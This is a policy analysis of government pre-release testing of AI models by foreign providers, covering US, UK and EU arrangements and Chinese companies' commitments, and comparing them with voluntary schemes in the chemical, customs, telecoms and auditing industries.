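Critics of the August framework argued it burdens American companies and leaves their Chinese competitors alone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, thought the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

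Under its terms, the framework restricts nobody, and its exemption for open-weight models can benefit Meta and Nvidia as well as Moonshot. The administration can point to this in reply, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days while it dealt with officials, and no US agency could have persuaded Moonshot to do the same.

Chinese companies have also held back weights for a similar time, 11 days to two weeks. But Z.ai and Moonshot were already selling hosted access to their models during those delays, while most of OpenAI's customers had to wait for access.

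How much a delay matters depends on how far ahead the American company is. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. A 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The lead may be much smaller in ordinary coding, which far more customers pay for. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. If the models are that close, an American company could lose some customers during a month's delay, though neither Chan nor Venkatasubramanian pointed to any who had switched.

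CAISI has published detailed accounts of Chinese models' weaknesses but keeps most of its findings on recent American models private, which gives American companies a chance to fix faults before anyone hears about them. The published reports could also be used as evidence for restrictions on Chinese models, as *Just Security* recommends, so staying outside the scheme does not protect a company from its results.

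Earlier US export controls may have made the imbalance worse by giving Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights. The controls left these companies short of advanced chips, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported Chan's view that the shortage makes open weights more attractive to them, because other companies can run the models on their own hardware. The testing framework, written later, leaves out models whose weights are public.

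## Explaining why some foreign providers cooperate

Foreign providers can cooperate with a government's testing even when that government buys little from them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, yet all three have let UK AISI test models before release. The British state is a small customer for OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. If it spent £50 million a year with OpenAI (an invented figure), that would be about 0.5% of the company's 2025 revenue. Chinese companies, by contrast, have almost nothing to do with US testing, and the US government buys almost nothing from them.

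The companies may hope to sell more to Britain later. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the British government in 2025 about using AI in public services. But both were already submitting models by then, and neither memorandum committed the government to buy anything.

### From the Bletchley promises to regular testing

In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of companies backed a plan for governments to test models before and after release. The plan was not legally binding, and it did not specify how early a company should hand over a model or what the testers would tell the company afterwards.

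The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and how it would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

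Access improved within months. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart. The two institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. By September 2025 the companies were also providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind has since signed a new research memorandum with the institute.

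This access became less secure in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep other new models from British testers. The companies restored access 17 days after the request became public, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### Why American companies let Britain test their models

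The institute's technical skill can't explain the original promises, because it had barely started work in November 2023. Skill better explains why access deepened later. CyberScoop reported that by 2025 the institute's testers were finding faults the companies had missed, and that CAISI had made similar findings. But skill alone doesn't guarantee access, as there is no sign that the institute got worse at testing between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

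British intelligence and defence staff probably have classified knowledge about real attackers that a company's own testers lack, but outsiders can't tell how often this has led to a finding. American companies can also get this kind of help from their own government, so access to such knowledge is a fairly weak reason for them to work with Britain as well.

The timing suggests that the companies did not cooperate mainly out of fear of a British law. When they made their promises in 2023, Sunak was saying that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its manifesto of June 2024, a week before Anthropic announced that the institute had tested Sonnet. Labour had been well ahead in the polls, so Anthropic could have expected such rules. But after Labour won, the government repeatedly delayed the promised bill, and the companies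 gave the institute more access, not less. If they had mainly feared a law, they would probably have cooperated less as it became less likely.

The alliance with the US is the explanation with the best evidence. The UK and US governments agreed to work together on testing in April 2024, shortly before access improved. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Washington asked for the tests to stop in September 2026, and that they resumed only after it reversed the request. A week before the request became public, Dacombe (2026) wrote in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* that officials suspected the institute's access depended on the US government as well as on the companies.

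Washington's permission therefore seems necessary, at least for companies as exposed to the US government as these two, but it doesn't explain why they would want British tests. Mythos 5.1 also complicates the account, since nobody has established whether US officials had anything to do with Anthropic's decision to withhold it.

Concern for their reputations probably also encouraged companies to cooperate. Their leaders had made their promises in public beside heads of government, and Politico's report in April 2024 was embarrassing. Anthropic's first publicly announced British test came about two months later. However, preparations for it may have started before the report, and similar publicity in September 2026 didn't get Anthropic to explain itself.

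Taking part requires little effort and carries little regulatory risk, which may help explain why some foreign providers cooperate. UK AISI can't block a release or fine anyone, and its automated tests take only days. Its testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use it, including in the US. A company that has prepared a model for one institute can probably reuse some of that work for another.

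Some invented figures for Provider A, the US company in the earlier example, show how much its decision depends on delay. Suppose British government business is worth 2 to A, the test adds 5 in commercial revenue, and the free technical help is worth 10. There is no threat. Staff and security cost 5, and the expected cost of bad findings is another 5. If the British test runs alongside the American one and causes no extra delay, A's benefits are 17 and its costs are 10, so it takes part. But A's delay cost was 200 for 30 days, or almost 7 a day. One extra day would use up nearly all of the surplus of 7, and A would refuse if the delay were two days.

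This makes Clegg's objection serious. Ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, and a company that accepts one extra test may not accept ten. Governments that want access without offering much in return have a good reason to share tests or accept each other's results.

### The European Union's voluntary code

The European Union also asks foreign companies to volunteer, but it backs the request with a law. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

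A company that chooses not to sign the code must still meet its legal duties and show in some other way that it does, as TechInformed explained. Signers could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. In the earlier inequality, signing therefore lowers the chance of a penalty and perhaps its size. The Trump administration accused the Commission, the EU's executive, of forcing American companies to sign.

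Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signers that August. The European Commission listed 21 for the whole Code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada and Mistral from France. The responses that stand out are:

- Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path.
- xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the EU of "overreach" in the rest.
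- No Chinese company is on the list.

The Act covers foreign providers that supply the European market, as Gao (2026) told Chinese readers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, so a Chinese company that does so is bound by it even if it refuses to sign. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt it from the Act if it poses systemic risk, whereas the US framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models altogether.

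Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model's availability, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a small company, the fixed sum matters more. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so 3% would be only about $3 million, while €15 million (roughly $17 million) would be about a sixth of that revenue.

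The Commission has few staff for the powers it holds. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in dealings with the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. He found the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

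Most of the big US companies had signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, though its power to do so was already certain to take effect. Economists' models of voluntary agreements predict roughly this behavior. Meta and the Chinese companies didn't sign, despite the binding law. They may have thought that the Code required more than the law did, or that their European business was too small to justify the paperwork. The missing signatures don't show whether these companies are complying with the law in other ways.

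### How the EU got access to Mythos

Anthropic's talks with the EU in 2026 are a better test of the law's influence, because they concerned access to a particular model. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could outperform most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. European officials wanted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have access to it. There was only an offer in June, although accounts of the episode often date the agreement to that month.

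| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | 30 members of the European Parliament call for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declines a hearing, citing short notice. |
| 29 May | Commission officials meet Anthropic in San Francisco. |
| 1 June | News outlets report that Anthropic has offered ENISA access. |
| 12–30 June | US export controls restrict foreign access to Mythos 5. |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect. |
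| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5. |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that, under the June offer, ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. That would have made ENISA closer to a trusted partner than to a regulator inspecting a product. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that the offer was also the first expansion of Mythos access beyond the United States and Britain.

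The Commission had made clear that it would seek access to Mythos even if Anthropic refused. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in May that once the AI Office had its powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model. Anthropic made its offer about two months before those powers began, which would be consistent with a company expecting to have to give access anyway and wanting to negotiate the terms itself.

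Another explanation is that OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to one of its own models, which made Anthropic look uncooperative by comparison. The EU also caused some of the delay after June. Its officials still had to arrange secure handling, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US export controls were in force for only 18 of the 101 days between the reported offer and the confirmation, so they can't account for most of the wait, though they may have made Anthropic more cautious afterwards.

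OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra, giving ENISA access within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The same law applied to both companies, so it can't explain the difference. OpenAI was already selling Astra, while Anthropic had given Mythos only to approved partners and was probably more worried about losing control of it.

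The Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Regnier credited "constructive engagement". Neither side has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received or what safeguards it has, so outsiders can't tell whether ENISA got the deep access that UK AISI normally asks for or access closer to a customer's.

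### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set limits beyond which the company would consider risks intolerable and explain how it would stay within them. Signers also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

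Zhipu missed the deadline. By March 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. None was Chinese, but three were from countries friendly to the United States: Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi. G42 needed US approval to buy advanced chips and had a large investment from Microsoft, so it had good reason to look responsible to Washington.

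Signing the Seoul commitments did not improve Zhipu's position in the United States. The US government put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after it signed and a few weeks before its safety framework was due. Publishing the framework early might not have changed that decision, because officials objected to Zhipu's alleged help for China's military, which a safety framework would not address. The safeguards that Z.ai added to GLM-5.3 in August 2026 fit what it had promised in Seoul, but the company had other reasons for adding them.

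In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued the following month that Chinese and Western companies' promises were becoming more similar.

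DeepSeek's later conduct was mixed. It published safety tests of its R1 model in Nature in September 2025, a real step towards openness, though eight months after the model's release. But about five months after making its commitments, it released R1-0528, the updated version that CAISI found easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek could have tested this version carefully and still released it with weak refusals, since the commitments set no minimum standard.

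Neither promise required a company to give a model to a foreign government, so a Chinese company could keep both without speaking to CAISI.

These signatures show that Chinese companies will make safety promises when the promises demand little of them and their own government approves. Beijing seems less comfortable with information going to American companies. In September 2026, China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). A company under such investigation would hesitate to send an unreleased model to the US government.

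### The Paris Call

The most recent international promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026 after a meeting with about 50 participants. Published lists of the signers differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan.

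The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. No Chinese company appears on either list.

Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Evaluation should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already works with UK AISI may not need to do anything new. The text sets no deadlines and no common risk limits, and it does not require anyone to give a government early access. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak.

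Several signers of the Paris Call publish open weights, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The text made it easier for them to sign because it commits developers only to acknowledging the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, while preserving the benefits of open models. Signing such a mild promise is weak evidence of what an open-weight provider would do if a government asked for its next model a month early.

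### Conditions that recur

The table compares three relationships between governments and foreign providers. In two of them the providers have given the government access, and in the third there is no public sign that they have.

| Condition | Britain and US companies | The EU and US companies | The US government and Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The provider's own government allows it** | Usually; US officials reportedly interrupted access in September 2026 | Yes, once Washington had lifted its June export controls | Doubtful; China is tightening controls on AI exports |
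| **The testers can't punish the provider** | UK AISI has no regulatory powers | ENISA can't impose fines under the AI Act, though the Commission can | CAISI is in the department that runs export controls |
| **The provider gets something useful** | Skilled testing at no charge | Easier compliance for signers of the Code | Possibly technical help, if staff may see the results |
| **Refusal has a cost that cooperation would avoid** | Mostly embarrassment | Closer scrutiny and, since August, possible fines | Little; most restrictions have other causes |
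| **The provider already works with the testers** | Since 2023 or 2024 | Since about spring 2026 for Mythos | No known working relationship |

Among the conditions for cooperation, permission from the provider's own government has the strongest evidence. In the 2026 dispute, access stopped when the US government reportedly objected and returned when it relented, which is close to an experiment. The evidence for the other conditions is weaker because American companies dealing with friendly governments tend to meet several of them at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter.

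Britain got access without much of a threat, so a threat is not essential. The EU had a stronger threat but got Mythos later than Britain. The threat may still have helped the EU, because Britain started with advantages that could explain its earlier access, including an experienced testing institute and a close intelligence relationship with the United States.

The separation between testers and enforcers may help explain why some foreign providers cooperate. F, the expected cost of bad findings in the earlier inequality, is fairly low when a company gives a model to an institute that can't fine it, even if officials elsewhere in the government might eventually read the results. CAISI, however, is in the same department as the bureau that imposed export controls on Anthropic and put Z.ai on the Entity List. American companies accept this because they are exposed to the US government anyway.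 A Chinese company would be taking on a risk that it can currently avoid, at least until it publishes the weights.

American politicians are giving Chinese companies little reason to take that risk. A joint congressional report of 20 November 2026, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks. It attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models and has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Its recommendations fall under five headings, including building an American alternative and imposing costs on illicit extraction, but none about working with Chinese developers.

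Chinese companies have some reasons to cooperate with foreign government testers. Z.ai wants foreign programmers to trust it, MiniMax has American customers, and smaller companies could probably use free expert testing. Britain might find it easier than the United States to get their cooperation, because UK AISI can't punish anyone. But UK AISI works closely with CAISI, and the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together. A Chinese company that gave the British an unreleased model would have to assume that the Americans might see the results.

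## Using voluntary schemes in other industries as a guide

Government testing of AI models is too new to show how companies behave over many years. Governments have been asking polluters, importers and telecoms suppliers to cooperate for much longer, and researchers have had time to check the results.

A voluntary scheme in another industry is a useful guide only if its companies faced a choice similar to the AI provider's. The two cases should match mainly on who bears the burden of cooperating, what a company loses by refusing, and whether the government has legal authority over it. US inspectors can visit a chemical plant in Ohio whether or not its owner joins a voluntary programme, so the owner has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The plant is therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI, which operates under US law, but a poor guide to Moonshot, which has its offices in Beijing.

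### The 33/50 programme and self-selection

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The companies paid for the cuts and mostly set their own targets. They faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out. The agency's final record, EPA (1999), counts 1,294 participants among 10,167 eligible companies. The EPA concentrated on the largest polluters, and 64% of those joined.

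Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, while other companies cut theirs by 40%. The apparent effect of participating depends on the starting date and on which companies the comparison includes. The first two rows of the table below use the EPA's totals, and the other two come from *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011).

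| Companies and period | Participants' cut | Other companies' cut | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible companies, 1988–95 | 63.9% | 40.4% | 23.5 |
| All eligible companies, 1990–95 | 54.6% | 35.8% | 18.8 |
| Companies in the EPA's participation data, 1991–95 | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 |
| 368 publicly traded companies, 1991–95 | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 |

The EPA sent its first invitations in March 1991, but participants had already made about a third of their seven-year cut by 1990, so counting from 1988 credits the programme with reductions made before it began. The gap between participants and non-participants disappears among publicly traded companies, perhaps because these companies are more alike than polluters in general.

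That comparison doesn't fully correct for self-selection, because companies that expected to cut pollution anyway may have been more willing to join. Vidovic and Khanna therefore compared facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Of these 2,034 facilities, 126 had also made their own commitment. They used facts such as each facility's total emissions to estimate how likely it was to commit, and used that estimate in place of its actual decision. They found no link between a facility's commitment and lower releases.

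Other researchers disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and corrected for self-selection. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found faster cuts at participating facilities and concluded that company-level records understate the effect. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its facilities took part, which would make participants and non-participants look more alike.

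The studies used different comparison groups, which may explain part of the disagreement. If 33/50 did reduce pollution, the effect was probably much smaller than the EPA's totals suggest. Joining also did not guarantee that a company would cut its releases, since 186 companies missed their pledges and their combined releases rose by about 1% between 1990 and 1995.

Innes and Sam tested the EPA's promise of neutral enforcement on 319 manufacturers. They found that companies in the voluntary scheme got less regulatory scrutiny after joining, and that they had joined partly because they expected this. The threat term in the earlier inequality was therefore probably above zero, despite the EPA's promise. An AI provider might similarly doubt a government's assurance that refusing a test has no consequences.

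A later programme in Ohio suggests that inviting a company to take part can change its behaviour even if it declines. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest emitters to set five-year reduction goals in return for publicity and technical help. Only 44 joined, along with nine companies without a formal invitation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) matched participants with similar facilities and compared emissions before and after the programme began. It found that invited facilities cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined.

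A likely reason is that companies learned from the letter that the state was watching them. If so, comparing the companies that joined with those that refused would miss much of the effect, because both groups had changed. A government request to a US AI provider could work the same way. A Chinese provider might ignore such a request if US officials had no obvious way to follow it up.

### Industry codes and outside checks

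The chemical industry's main US trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and several years of falling public confidence. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that it had never done so.

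Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, the opposite of the pattern among the AI companies that signed the White House's 2023 commitments. Members also improved more slowly than nonmembers.

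When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on the few companies that joined or left Responsible Care during the period, so it is weak evidence that the program was harmless. Neither analysis found that the program helped.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for self-selection in another way. They looked for reasons a company might join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant persuades the company to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. If membership reduces pollution, the Louisiana plant's pollution should then fall.

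Before this correction, membership was associated with about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee. Afterwards, the estimate fell to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original difference apparently came from the kind of company that joined. But in a later analysis of 3,278 plants, the same researchers estimated that membership raised pollution by 15.9%. Correcting for self-selection can therefore shrink an apparent effect but leave its size uncertain, because the result still depends on the sample and the correction's assumptions.

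ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its environmental impact, has a better record. A company pays an outside auditor to certify that it has the required management system, but the standard doesn't limit pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others, even after correcting for self-selection. A companion paper by Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certification also improved facilities' compliance with the Clean Air Act.

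Later results have been uneven. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) found that certification might reduce on-site pollution at large companies in US transport manufacturing. It suggested that reducing pollution at smaller companies, or pollution sent off site, might require other incentives or regulation.

ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, but outside checks may not explain the difference. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists impartial checks among the features of successful programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. However, Responsible Care later required outside certification, and preliminary estimates show no significant fall in emissions as a result. The White House Accord also requires outside auditors, which makes it more like ISO 14001 than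 the early version of Responsible Care, but this evidence suggests that auditors alone may not change much.

### Faster border crossings for trusted traders

US Customs launched the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) in November 2001, after the 11 September attacks. A company describes how it protects its cargo, fixes any weaknesses, and lets customs officers visit to check. In return, Customs promises fewer inspections and quicker treatment at the border. Importers, transport companies and customs brokers can join, as can manufacturers in Canada and Mexico.

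The programme has more than 11,400 members, according to Customs, and they handle over half of US imports by value. Membership is attractive because members benefit on every shipment. Suppose a Mexican manufacturer sends 1,000 lorries a year across the border, and joining cuts its inspection rate from 5% to 1%. If each inspection costs it $1,000 in delays and fees, it saves $40,000 a year. It would join if better fences, seals and record-keeping cost less than that.

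The benefit of joining a voluntary scheme can also depend on whether other companies join. To use the fast lanes on the Mexican border, the manufacturer, the haulier and the importer must all be members, and the driver needs separate approval. A large US importer can therefore press its foreign suppliers to join, even if US officials have little direct influence over them.

The evidence that members get the promised benefits is weaker than one would expect from the membership figures. Customs has told importers that members are four to six times less likely to face an inspection. But in 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found Customs' data too unreliable to show whether members benefited. In its preliminary analysis, the office did not consistently find fewer inspections or shorter waits for members. In a 2007 University of Virginia survey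 of members, about a third said that the benefits outweighed the costs, and another quarter said the two were about equal.

A company might reasonably join because of a promised benefit, even if nobody has measured that benefit properly. But CTPAT is a poor guide to how the US government could attract Chinese AI providers, because foreign goods already have to wait in a queue that Customs controls, while a provider can publish its model weights online without waiting.

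CTPAT also depended on permission from foreign governments. At first, China did not let US customs officers inspect factories there, even when the American importer had volunteered. The two countries' customs services began joint visits in 2008.

### Huawei's testing centre in Britain

The Chinese company Huawei offers perhaps the closest precedent for testing a foreign AI provider. It began supplying equipment for BT's network in 2005 and later sold to other British phone and broadband companies. Its customers were commercial, but the government considered their networks critical to national security.

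In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where security-cleared staff examined its products and source code. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and in 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a larger part in running the centre, and in 2014 created an oversight board that published a report every year. A senior British cybersecurity official chaired the board, and Huawei had seats on it.

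The board's early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that the centre had dealt with the risks to national security. One difficulty was that the centre could not rebuild from the source code exactly the same software that British networks had installed, so its staff might have been inspecting different code from the code in use. Government testers face the same problem when a provider submits one version of a closed model and sells another. With an open-weight model, they can compare the published file with the one they tested.

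In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. The officials believed the cause was poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. In 2019 the board reported no material progress on the faults it had described the year before, and said the $2 billion was only a proposed budget for unspecified work.

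Huawei did make some repairs. The software for one 4G base station had contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. A later release had six copies in two versions. But in 2019 the centre found what the board considered a nationally significant flaw in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed it but introduced another major fault in the process. Years of inspection had produced detailed findings and specific fixes but had not changed how Huawei wrote software.

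The inspections also failed to protect Huawei's British business. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could not rely on the security of the parts Huawei would use instead. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told phone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

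The oversight board's criticism may have made that decision easier, but the main stated reason was the US chip restriction, which testing in Banbury could not have prevented. Cooperating with one government may therefore not protect a foreign AI provider from the actions of another.

Huawei still had strong reasons to accept the centre. British officials could put pressure on its customers, and it would probably have lost a valuable market if it had refused. Moonshot and Z.ai appear to have much less to lose in Britain, judging by the available sales figures, and people there can download their models without a British company's approval.

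### Inspections of Chinese companies' auditors

A 2002 US law requires accounting firms that audit US-listed companies to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), wherever the firms are based. For years the Chinese authorities refused to allow full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies could still sell shares in New York, so the refusal had little effect on them.

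Congress changed that in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted earlier that year to inventing about $300 million of sales. The law required US regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. More than 200 Chinese companies had US listings, and their combined value in September 2022 was about $775 billion.

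In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead such inspections. The two countries signed an agreement that August. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB chose the audits itself. In December it announced that it had gained complete access for the first time, which stopped the three-year countdown. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

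The law worked as a conditional threat because the Chinese side could avoid the penalty by meeting one clearly defined demand. It set a deadline and gave regulators no discretion to exempt a popular company. If Congress had expelled Chinese companies in 2020, Beijing would have had no reason to open the files. The threat probably wasn't the only influence, since Chinese share prices had fallen sharply and Beijing wanted to reassure foreign investors. But two decades of requests had failed, and full access came less than two years after the law passed.

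The accounting firms had a legal duty to accept the inspections throughout, so the scheme was not voluntary. The companies also had little say in whether to comply. Alibaba could not open its auditor's files without the Chinese government's consent, even though its shareholders would suffer if the government refused. The threat succeeded because it made refusal damaging enough for the government to change its position.

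Threatening to take away a company's market access unless it complies also has limits, because the company can give up that access instead. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of keeping their listings, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits.

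### Comparing the cases

The table covers the points that an assessor should match before applying any of these cases to an AI provider.

| Case | Who bears the cost | What refusal costs | Can the government reach the company? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **33/50** | The company | No formal penalty, but probably more scrutiny | Yes, through its US factories | Large cuts, but researchers dispute how many the programme caused |
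| **Responsible Care** | The company | Membership of the trade association | The association ran the code, not the government | No sign of lower pollution, and perhaps an increase |
| **ISO 14001** | The company, which also pays the auditor | The certificate, and perhaps some customers | Private auditors do the checking | Lower emissions in the main US study, with uneven results since |
| **CTPAT** | The company | Possibly more inspections and longer waits | Yes, at the border | High membership, but unreliable data on benefits |
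| **Huawei's centre** | Huawei | Probably its British network business | Yes, through British phone companies | Many faults found, some repaired, and later exclusion from 5G |
| **Chinese audits** | The accounting firms, while Beijing gave up some control | US trading in the companies' shares | Yes, through US stock exchanges | Full access in 2022 |

In each of the foreign cases, the government controlled something the company needed to earn income, such as a border crossing, a phone network or a stock exchange. That control is mostly missing when a government tests Chinese providers' AI models. The environmental programmes are a better guide to US providers, and they suggest that high participation is weak evidence of changed behaviour.

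### Where AI differs

**AI releases are much faster.** The 33/50 programme gave companies four years to reach its final target, and Huawei's oversight board reported once a year on equipment that phone companies would keep for many years. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced its successor in August. An annual report on its models would mostly describe products that customers had already replaced. Slow findings still have some value, because a fault can pass from one model to the next if the company keeps the same training methods. But they come too late to affect the release they describe.

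**Anyone with a copy of a model's weights has the product.** Britain could order phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment because officials knew who owned it and where it was, but they could not do the same with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Copying also makes testing riskier for the provider of a closed model. An inspector can't reproduce Alibaba's business from an auditor's files, but someone who stole a model's weights would have the provider's main product.

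**Results are often secret.** Researchers could question the EPA's account of its 33/50 program because US law made every large polluter report its toxic releases, including companies that refused to join. The PCAOB publishes inspection reports, and Huawei's oversight board published its criticisms while Huawei was still selling to British networks. CAISI publishes so little about recent American models that researchers could not study the providers in the US scheme in the same way.

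## Choosing measures that would change a foreign provider's decision

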